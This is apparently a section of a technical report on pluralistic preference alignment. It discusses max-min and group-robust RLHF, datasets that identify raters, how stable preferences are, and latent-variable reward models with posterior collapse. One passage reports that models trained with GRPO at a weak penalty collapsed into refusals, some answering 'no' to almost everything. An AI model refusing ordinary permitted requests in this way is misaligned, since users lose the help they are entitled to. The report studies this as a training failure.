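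So max-min keeps several modes unless some compromise is worth more to the groups than an even chance of getting their favourite. A weaker penalty makes the switch to the compromise more abrupt. At β = 0.01, the compromise C almost never appears if it is worth 0.4 and almost always appears if it is worth 0.6.

The more groups max-min protects, the less a compromise has to be worth to them to displace their favourites. With ten groups, each with its own favourite that the other nine value at 0, a favourite's combined reward is only 0.1. At β = 0.1, a compromise worth 0.4 to everyone then makes up 67% of outputs, compared with 16% when there are two groups. This counts against using max-min to preserve variety in a population with many different tastes.

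A pooled Bradley-Terry reward can also produce this outcome. With two equal groups, it gives C 89% of outputs when C is worth 0.8, almost the same as max-min. The two methods give different results when the groups differ in size or in how strongly they hold their preferences.

Even without a compromise answer, max-min can fail to balance the groups' favourite answers on individual prompts, because it compares rewards averaged over all prompts. Suppose two groups prefer different answers to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the reward gap between the answers is 1 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, and on the second the gaps are reversed. Equal weights leave both groups equally well off overall, but the policy's answers vary little on either prompt. On the first, the combined reward favours group 1's answer by 0.3, so at β = 0.1 the policy gives that answer 95% of the time. On the second,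 it gives group 2's answer just as often.

### Where the rewards start from

Max-min compares the levels of different groups' rewards, but people's choices determine only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding 5 to every reward of one group could therefore shift all the weight to the other group, even though both groups' choices stay the same.

With the same preference data and the same max-min rule, the choice of zero point can reverse which answer is more common. Suppose group 1 prefers A to B by a reward gap of 3 and group 2 prefers B to A by a gap of 1. If each group's less-liked answer counts as 0, the max-min policy gives A in 25% of outputs, which equalizes the two groups' rewards, so the group with the stronger preference gets its answer less often. If each group's reward is instead measured as a loss from its best possible policy, equalizing the losses requires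 A in 75% of outputs.

Wang and colleagues use the latter kind of scale. They subtract the value of each group's own optimal policy from its reward, which turns the normalised reward into β log(π_u / π_ref). The max-min objective then minimises the largest alignment gap. It also rules out putting all the weight on one group unless every group's policy is the same, because D is zero when one group has all the weight and lower for some mix of weights.

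Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), takes policies that developers have already trained for single objectives and needs no further reinforcement learning. The optimal combination is a weighted product:

π*(y) ∝ product over u of π_u(y)^λ_u

The product penalises any answer to which one of the policies gives a low probability. Despite the method's name, it is not a mixture, which would pick one of the policies at random for each request. In the three-answer example with c = 0.8, neither conditional policy writes C more than 12% of the time, but their product writes it 91% of the time. A random mixture would write A, B and C 44%, 44% and 12% of the time. It would preserve all 1.41 bits of population variety without any knowledge of the user, but its expected reward would be 0.54, compared with 0.77 for the product.

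Wang and colleagues tested MPO with policies trained for positive and for concise film reviews, using Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. The learned weights settled at 0.386 and 0.614 and did better on the max-min objective than six fixed weightings from 0 to 1. This is direct evidence against the claim that one reward gets all the weight, at least on this normalised scale.

A larger test combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour policy fell to nearly zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the harmlessness policy already earning a high humour reward. When language models judged the outputs, however, the harmlessness policy beat the reference model on humour in only 46% of decided comparisons, compared with 57% for the humour policy. All three policies contributed at β = 0.5, where removing any one of them pushed the corresponding reward below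 the reference model's.

MPO won 46.3% of comparisons on its worst objective at β = 0.1 and 53.1% at β = 0.5, more than either rival method for combining objectives. These tests measured balance between qualities of an answer, but not how many different answers the combined policy gives or whether it satisfied distinct groups of people.

### Protecting groups without merging them

A worst-group objective can produce a different policy for each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the user's group to the prompt, as a number or a short description. Their method, GRPO (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same abbreviation), trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and minimises the loss of the group whose preferences the policy fits worst. After each sampled comparison,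 the algorithm raises the weight of that comparison's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the policy with a step proportional to the group's weight. It also corrects for the amount of data from each group so that small groups aren't disadvantaged.

Because the policy knows the group, it can give different groups different answers. An ideal policy would fit every group separately, whatever the weights. Ramesh and colleagues use this to prove that the robust problem has the same optimal policy as the ordinary one. The weights matter when a real model has limited capacity or data and must fit some groups better than others. Worst-group training of this kind can therefore protect between-user variety by stopping the model from learning the majority's preferences and neglecting the rest. It doesn't address the sharpness of each group's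 policy.

Ramesh and colleagues' main experiment makes that sharpness worse. It uses survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan that record the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. For training, however, they turn the most popular option into the preferred answer and a random other option into the rejected one, so a country split 40/35/25 looks the same as one that is nearly unanimous. The robust method reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed the difference between countries. But success at this task means predicting each country's most common opinion, and minority opinions within a country disappear.

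Another alternative is to give each group output in proportion to its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use pairwise comparisons to estimate which population shares are possible, then build a policy that reflects them. The comparisons allow a range of shares because different populations can produce the same data, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. Their axioms also require *Pareto efficiency*, which broadly means not choosing an option when everyone prefers another, and limit what evaluators can gain from strategic manipulation.

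In the 70/30 example, a proportional policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%. Population variety is 0.88 bits, the same as with conditional policies at β = 0.1. But all users draw from the same distribution, so 42% of answers are in the wrong style for the user who receives them.

Kim and colleagues also offer an adjustable compromise between proportionality and choosing the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons. The choice of compromise has a large effect on variety. Suppose 40% of people rank A first, C second and B last, another 40% rank B first, C second and A last, and 20% rank C first. C beats both A and B by 60 to 40. A policy that always chose the Condorcet winner would have no variety, while one that chose each option in proportion to the number of people who rank it first would have 1.52 bits of entropy.

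### The egalitarian case and its critics

Chakraborty and colleagues, citing the economist Amartya Sen, justify max-min by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that society should maximise the lowest utility that anyone has. The rule is appealing when one model serves everyone, because people in a small group can't outvote the majority in the comparison data, and the impossibility theorem indicates that their losses grow as their share shrinks. Under max-min, a group is no longer at a disadvantage because it is small.

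Max-min also removes the majority's advantage in numbers. If 99% of users want A, 1% want B and there is no compromise, max-min gives everyone B half the time. If users get a reward of 1 for the output they want and 0 for the other, the average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.98 under a proportional policy and 0.99 for always writing A. Ramesh and colleagues concede that a worst-group objective may be overly conservative and reduce average performance, and they propose a parameter that trades the two off. They leave open how to set it, which requires deciding how much the majority should give up for the minority.

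Max-min also depends heavily on accurate reward estimates for the groups that are hardest to measure. Wang and colleagues warn that poor estimates can lead to unintended behaviour. A small group often supplies little data, and if its estimated reward is too low, the algorithm gives the group more weight and optimises the faulty estimate more strongly.

Chakraborty and colleagues state the egalitarian rule for individuals, but their algorithm applies it to groups. Only a group's average reward counts, so someone with unusual tastes inside a large group has no more protection than under pooled training. Dividing the population into smaller groups would protect more people, but each additional group with its own favourite makes it easier for a compromise to replace all the favourites.

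## Human preference data: do people want different answers, and can the data show it?

In the calculations so far, we assumed that users' tastes differ by a known amount. We need data to find out whether real users differ that much and whether developers can learn the differences from the comparisons they collect. Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, but two large ones do.

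### Two datasets that identify the rater

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to census data in Britain and the United States. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. In later turns they rated pairs of answers from the model they had liked best. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

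Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling firm YouGov. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers then built a separate dataset, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 paid annotators from the same countries made 233,319 comparisons, again by choosing among four answers. The researchers told them to follow their own opinion, not what a company might want. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts.

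PRISM's survey suggests that people share some preferences and differ on others. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

The ratings also seem to show strong disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found that US participants picked even the most popular model as their top choice only 45% of the time when it was an option. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

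### How much of the disagreement is stable

People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their choices after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

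Suppose a person picks their favoured answer with probability q each time, independently. If they judge the same pair of answers twice, their choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 68% agreement means that q is 80%. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. If a population were split 70/30 between opposite tastes, two random people would disagree in 47% of comparisons, but they would disagree in 32% even if everyone had the same taste.

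The same arithmetic weakens the PRISM result. If everyone preferred the same model and picked its answer over any single rival 80% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, they would choose it 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 57%, of the time. The observed 45% is lower, so tastes may really differ, but most of the votes for other models could be noise. This is only a rough estimate, because ten people are too few to measure the consistency rate precisely.

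PRISM contains some accidental repeats, where the same person wrote very similar prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these pairs to check consistency in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, counting a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The average difference was 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% rate. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by nearly 60 on average. The true rate may therefore be well above 19.9%.

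In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences the person constructed on the spot. They chose these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

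Noise in preference data doesn't always average out, and it can look like a difference in taste. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. A user-conditioned reward model could learn this difference as a personal tolerance for harm. Even consistent annotators may disagree for reasons other than taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, so the two are answering different questions.

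Some evidence points to stable differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged how one sentence relates to another and explained their decisions. The annotators used the labels in different proportions and had recognisable writing habits. But these labelling and writing habits may have little to do with the chatbot answers a person wants.

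Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment estimates how much disagreement is stable. Community Alignment could show how often different people disagree about the same answers, but separating taste from noise would also require asking each person the same question again.

The five-country survey has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues scored participants on two dimensions from research on world values: from *traditional* values, such as religion and deference to authority, to *secular-rational* ones, and from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression*. For each prompt, three of the four answers were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Participants' average scores formed a single peak near the balanced position, with many people in every quadrant.

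However, each score is based on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, and the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per dimension. If people chose at random among the other three answers, their scores would also form one broad peak in the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey is good evidence that people will choose traditional or survival-oriented answers when they can, but weaker evidence that particular people consistently want them.

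### When all the candidates are alike

Even people who choose consistently can't reveal a preference between answers they never see. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two users tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One would like an answer that draws on their faith, and the other would like a secular one. The researcher samples four answers from a language model, but all four are secular, so both users pick the clearest one.

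In the earlier notation, a user's reward is a shared part s(y) plus a personal part d_u(y). The comparison depends on

r_u(A) − r_u(B) = s(A) − s(B) + d_u(A) − d_u(B)

If A and B are equally secular and the users differ only in religion, the personal terms cancel and both users have the same choice probabilities. A reward model given their identities therefore learns the same reward for both, and the conditional policies are identical. More users, more comparisons or a better model of the user would not help, because the data contain no information about how the users' preferences differ.

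Sampling from several models helps only if the models differ. Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 21 models to the survey's prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. On average, a set of four independently sampled answers contained a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

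Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four answers together and telling it that the answers should represent diverse values. This raised coverage to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, though the instruction didn't mention either kind.

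To test whether this improves learning, the researchers built three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: four independent samples from one model, the original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately dissimilar answers from one model. A GPT-4o judge, instructed to favour one of the four values, chose the best answer in each set. The researchers trained models on these choices, and the same judge then compared each model's answers from before and after training. A 50% win rate means training had no effect. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

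| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, dissimilar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one had little effect, while using dissimilar candidates from a single model had a large effect. Most other methods showed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions. In one, the researchers merely showed the 8-billion-parameter model ten examples of survival-oriented choices, and dissimilar candidates gave a win rate of 42.8%, below the 49.4% from the original PRISM answers.

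The results for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, are harder to interpret. When trained on the ordinary candidates with a weak KL penalty (low β), models tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore often used a stronger penalty with the ordinary candidates, up to 0.4 compared with 0.1 for the dissimilar ones, so part of the gain from dissimilar candidates may come from the weaker penalty. Most of the DPO runs used the same β throughout, so they are a better test of the candidates' effect.

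The experiment shows that the candidate pool can prevent a learner from detecting a preference, even with thousands of labelled examples. It doesn't show how well a model would learn from people, since a single automated judge with a fixed goal made all the choices. Community Alignment uses human annotators and dissimilar candidates, but a single model still generates those candidates to represent diverse values, so the data can't reveal a preference that the model's responses don't reflect.

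The survey also gives a reason not to overstate the mismatch between models and people, since many people evidently like what models already write, whatever values it expresses. Participants chose the default answer from four options 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

### What changes when different people do the rating

If groups of raters want different things, models trained on their feedback should behave differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally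 aware than white participants did.

Two groups can rate answers differently and still have the same preferences, since a group that rates every answer higher by the same amount ranks them in the same order. The training experiments are therefore more informative. Across seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. The emotional awareness score was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

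Technical choices often mattered more. Training on a five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained model, compared with 0.198 for a yes-or-no scale. When training targeted both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

How the researchers handled disagreement had one of the largest effects. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a meaningful signal and that preserving it makes alignment more inclusive. But replacing each answer's ratings with their average lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much, even though the average doesn't record who disagreed. Using one randomly chosen rating per answer lowered it by only 0.146. A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels noise and keeps gradations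 that a majority vote discards. The outcome was also lower toxicity for everyone rather than a better fit to each group, and the researchers generated answers at temperature 0, so the study can't show whether any of these choices affects variety.

### Groups or individuals

Demographic groups are convenient for conditioning because developers can ask users which groups they belong to, but people in the same group still differ widely. Within each of Ali and colleagues' groups, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the five-country survey, preferences varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

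Group differences are larger in PRISM's more contentious conversations. One model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. But Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people ranked the top ten models very differently, so some of these shifts may reflect small samples. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) found that written principles derived from one PRISM group's choices predicted another group's poorly. However, it used only choices on which the groups were already known to be unusual, and had only 30 and 80 pairs.

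Knowing which person is rating can improve predictions of their ratings more than knowing their demographic group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that adding demographics reduced the error in predicting individual ratings by about 10%. It also cites an earlier model on the same data whose average error was 0.81 with demographics alone and 0.61 with annotator identity added. Annotator identity did not help in the paper's own model, however, so the gain depends on the method.

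Self-descriptions are also an imperfect guide to which answers people prefer. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, gives the example of a retired man aged 55 to 64 who wrote that people are stronger when they work together. A developer couldn't tell from this whether he prefers long or short answers. *Drift* (2025) warns that a PRISM participant's written profile may not match the preferences behind their ratings.

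Individual choices are more direct evidence, but each person supplies few of them. If only 15% of candidate sets include a traditional answer, someone who makes 19 comparisons has about three chances to choose one. With so few chances, a person who picks their favoured kind 80% of the time would look like the opposite type about one time in ten. If the person made 67 comparisons and 60% of the sets included a traditional answer, there would be about 40 chances and the risk would be negligible. But this covers only one trait, and people's tastes have many. Pooled training can reduce noise by adding raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderately reliable ratings of audio answers require three or four people per item. For one user's own tastes, the only remedies are to ask that user more questions or borrow information from people who choose similarly.

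The data therefore support treating individual tastes as the target and using groups to pool scarce data. These groups need not be demographic. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes inferring a description of a person's values from their example ratings, and latent-variable reward models similarly infer a vector for each person.

### A choice between two answers is not a demand for variety

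Even a perfect record of individual choices would not show whether a person wants different answers to the same request. When someone picks one story plot over another, the data record which plot they liked better, but not whether they would want the same plot the next time they asked. A novelist looking for ideas might pick plot A over plot B every time and still be better served by one of each than by two copies of A.

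The opposite case is ambiguous as well. Suppose someone picks A in 80% of repeated comparisons and B in the rest. They may be careless, their preference may depend on context, or they may enjoy a change. Bradley-Terry gives all three the same reward gap of about 1.4, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy then writes A about a million times as often as B. That is reasonable if the choices of B were mistakes, but otherwise it removes an answer the user sometimes wanted.

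People can disagree about which answer is best without wanting variety, because someone whose favourite differs from the majority's may find the majority's answer almost as good. PRISM's ratings provide some information about this because they record how much better one answer seemed than another. To find out whether people value variety itself, researchers would have to let them compare whole sets of answers to the same prompt, including sets of nearly identical answers.

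## Reward-model tests: inferring a hidden preference variable

Latent-variable reward models use everyone's choices to learn how tastes vary, then use a few of one person's choices to infer that person's tastes. An earlier method addressed the easier problem of finding the answers people disagree about.

### Detecting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method *distributional preference learning* (DPL). It gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that someone picks A over B is

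Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides people gets a large σ, and more data would not shrink it, because σ stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of comparisons.

To summarise a whole dataset, they compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on both together, although the model's input did not include which instruction applied to each comparison. A low r² does not prove that tastes differ, because raters' random errors also count as hidden context and lower it.

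DPL also doesn't identify which user holds which view. Suppose that in one population, half the users like answer A and dislike answer B, while the other half feel the opposite. In a second population, half the users like both answers and half dislike both. If people choose at random when indifferent, then in both populations A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other and half of those with an answer that everyone rates in the middle. DPL therefore learns the same spreads for both populations. Personalising the choice between A and B would help everyone in the first population and nobody in the second.

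Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to rank answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, and this rule reduced that to 13%. The rule can also reduce variety because, like max-min training, it can favour a compromise over answers that some users love.

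### How Variational Preference Learning works

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues, infers a user's tastes from several comparisons made by that person. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into a vector. An encoder network then takes the user's labelled pairs, usually two to eight, and combines them into a normal distribution over the latent preference variable z. The mean is the best estimate of the user's tastes, and the variance measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

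The reward model then takes a sample of z and the vector for a new answer and outputs a score, r(answer, z). The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a choice probability, as it does in a pooled model.

Nobody observes z, so training would ideally average the probability of each choice over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximises

average of log P(choice | z) − w × KL(q(z | user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

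Here q is the encoder's distribution for the user, and p is the *prior*, the distribution of z before the system has seen any choices. When w is 1, this quantity is a lower bound on the true log-probability of the choices. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises the encoder when q moves away from p. This penalty is separate from the KL penalty on the policy. Poddar and colleagues call its weight β, but this report uses w to distinguish the two penalties.

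A new user compares a few pairs, and the encoder runs once on the answers to estimate z, the hidden preference variable, with no further training. Some pairs are much more informative than others, since a pair on which everyone agrees can't distinguish one user from another. In simulated tasks, choosing the pairs expected to be most informative about z gave the same performance with half as many comparisons.

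### Reward scales and the sharpness of each user's policy

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. In their numerical example, one value of z gives rewards of 100 and 50, and another gives 50 and 0. These differ only by a shift of 50, which has no effect on the optimal policy. Multiplying the rewards would change the gap between them and therefore the choice probabilities.

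The problem they observed is still real. If a user picks A 90% of the time, the data fix the reward gap at about 2.2. If the user always picks A, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the learned gap depends on when training stops. Suppose two users always pick the long answer, but the model learns a gap of 2 for one and 8 for the other. With a policy penalty of β = 2, the first user's policy produces the long answer 73% of the time and the second user's produces it 98% of the time. Doubling all of a user's rewards has the same effect as halving β for that user.

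Their solution replaces the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer an answer to others in a comparison set, which is a Borda count for one user. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the odds between two equally common answers can't exceed about 22,000 to one.

However, sharpness now depends on the comparison set. Suppose a user picks A over B 90% of the time. If the set contains only the rival answer, the gap is 0.8, and at β = 0.1 the policy favours A by about 3,000 to one. If the set has 100 answers, and A and B almost always beat the other 98, the gap shrinks to 0.008 and the policy writes A rather than B only 52% of the time. The user gets more variety, but the policy barely reflects the preference for A. Poddar and colleagues tested the rescaling on simulated robots, where it generally improved success rates, but not on policies that write text.

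### Different goals for different simulated users

Those robot tests are the direct evidence that a latent variable can change what a policy does. In one, users wanted an agent to reach different places in a maze. The policy trained on the pooled reward settled on a wrong goal, while the z-conditioned policy reached each user's goal about as often as a policy that was given the goal. It also worked with ten possible goals. In another, a robot had to put a bowl in one of five places in a home, and VPL outperformed the pooled and distributional models with 100 simulated users.

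Outputs still differed between users in these tests, but no user wanted variety in their own outputs. The bowl-placing robot always chose the place with the highest inferred reward, so a user who liked two places equally would always have seen the bowl in the same one.

The language experiments tested only the reward model, measuring how often it gave the higher score to the answer that a simulated user preferred. In the *Pets* dataset, two types of user both rank birds first and rabbits last but disagree about dogs and cats. *UF-P-2* and *UF-P-4* use UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated on several qualities. Each simulated user cares about only one quality, which is either helpfulness or honesty in UF-P-2. UF-P-4 adds users who care about instruction-following or truthfulness. The table gives accuracy for models based on GPT-2.

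| Test set | Pooled | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The pooled model scored about 95% on the full Pets data although it had not learned that the two types disagree. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of personalisation when most comparisons are uncontroversial. Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the choices given to the encoder at test time. VPL still beat the other models when a quarter of the choices were reversed. When half were reversed, the choices carried no information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the pooled model. This is good evidence that VPL's advantage came from the users' choices.

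### When the latent variable carries nothing

In posterior collapse, the encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution of z, and the reward model learns not to use z. Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this happens to VPL.

The training objective makes such a failure possible. By the same algebra as for conditional policies, the average penalty on z across users is at least as large as the information z carries about the user. In the 70/30 example, knowing a user's group raises the average log-probability of a choice by 0.32, while encoding the group adds at least 0.61 to the penalty. If each z is used to predict only one comparison, encoding the group can raise the objective only if w is below about 0.52, so when w is 1 the objective is higher if the model ignores z.

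Kim and Kim used far smaller weights, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and still saw collapse. They measured it with *active units*, the number of dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably from one evaluation sample to another:

active units = number of dimensions j for which Var(μ_j) > 0.005

The table shows accuracy, followed in brackets by the percentage of the 1,024 dimensions that were active. SPL, or Swap-guided Preference Learning, is Kim and Kim's method. All results are for Llama-3.2-3B, whose pooled reward model scored 62.3% on UF-P-2 and 57.1% on UF-P-4.

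| w | VPL, UF-P-2 | SPL, UF-P-2 | VPL, UF-P-4 | SPL, UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.0% (0%) | 62.6% (73%) | 56.9% (0%) | 61.5% (77%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.3% (14%) | 62.7% (70%) | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (77%) |

On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any weight and was no more accurate than the pooled model. When Kim and Kim replaced its inferred z with random noise from the prior, the predictions hardly changed.

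The encoder probably never found a useful signal, because a penalty this small could not have outweighed a z that improved predictions. With no gain in prediction to offset it, the penalty then shrank z towards the prior. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback and complex text make z hard to learn, and that the reward model already gets enough information from the prompt and answer. The second suggestion can be only partly right, because SPL gained more than four percentage points by using z.

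Scarce data may not be the main cause either. When Kim and Kim gave VPL only two to four pairs per user, the share of its dimensions that were active rose from zero to 31%, but accuracy stayed at the pooled level.

Counting active units also doesn't show whether z is useful. Comparing accuracy with a pooled model's tests this more directly. On UF-P-2 at the middle weight, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, yet its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the pooled model's. The evaluation samples differ in both the simulated users' tastes and the questions they answered, so a dimension can be active because it reflects the questions. A dimension that varies too little to count as active could still matter if the reward model amplifies it.

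### Learning from a user's opposite

SPL starts from a check that reverses every choice in a user's labelled pairs, creating an imaginary annotator with opposite preferences. An encoder that gives this annotator the same z as the original user has learned nothing about preferences. On Pets, Kim and Kim found that reversing the choices flipped the sign of z's mean in a successful VPL run and left the variance almost unchanged. In a collapsed run, neither the mean nor the variance changed.

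SPL turns this pattern into a training target. It adds a loss that is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the two sets of variances match:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here cos is cosine similarity, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η, set to 0.1, gives the second part less weight. SPL also passes z through a *normalising flow*, a series of invertible transformations that can turn a normal distribution into one with several peaks. The flow uses an additional encoder output, which SPL splits in two. The part that changes sign when the choices are reversed only shifts z, and the part that keeps its sign only rescales z. Finally, SPL uses z to scale and shift the vector for each answer before the reward model scores it.

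With Llama-3.1-8B on UF-P-4, the swap loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, while the flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either the swap loss or the new way of feeding z into the reward model to the flow raised accuracy to about 62%, and using all three gave 62.2%. The flow also depends on the reversed annotator, which helps mainly through the flow.

The reversed annotator is unrealistic, though, because reversing every choice also reverses preferences that everyone shares. For example, a user who likes honest answers becomes one who likes dishonest answers. The swap loss therefore trains the encoder to detect which answer a person chose, but doesn't specifically train it to detect how real users differ.

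SPL's advantage also shrinks when it has little data on each user. With two to four pairs per user, its accuracy on UF-P-4 was 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the pooled model.

### Two results for UF-P-2

Poddar and colleagues reported a 25-point advantage for VPL over the pooled model on UF-P-2, but Kim and Kim found almost none. The two papers probably used the name UF-P-2 for different comparisons.

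Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000. A pooled model has to score about 50% on such data, because any answer it favours is wrong for one of the types. Kim and Kim's pooled model scored 62%. If both types are equally common and label the same pairs, they must agree on at least a quarter of the pairs for a pooled model to score that high. Kim and Kim's dataset is also much larger, with 55,636 training samples, though some could repeat a comparison with different example choices.

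Agreement between the types leaves less for z to improve and makes the choices that the encoder sees less informative. In Poddar and colleagues' version of UF-P-2, the types disagree on every example pair. Their Llama-2 experiments drew these examples from a fixed list of 16 pairs, so an encoder could have learned which answers each type gives to those pairs without learning to recognize helpfulness or honesty. Kim and Kim also used a list of 16, but the choices on it may have distinguished the types less well.

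Poddar and colleagues also used older models (GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B) than Kim and Kim, who used Llama-3 models. Model size may matter, because VPL scored 99.7% on Pets with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 75.3% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

The penalty on z also differs. Poddar and colleagues list its weight as 0 for their UltraFeedback experiments, so nothing pulled z towards the prior. This removes one cause of collapse, but VPL trains its policy on values of z drawn from the prior, so real users' z values could lie far from those used in training.

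Even SPL's gain on UF-P-2 is small. If the types disagreed on half of Kim and Kim's pairs and the gain came entirely from those pairs, a one-point overall improvement would mean about 52% accuracy on them.

### A shared reward in disguise

A collapsed system looks personalised because it still asks new users questions and computes a z for each of them, but every user gets the pooled reward. In the 70/30 example at β = 0.1, collapse would remove almost all population variety. With two equal groups, population variety would not change, so only a comparison between users would reveal the collapse.

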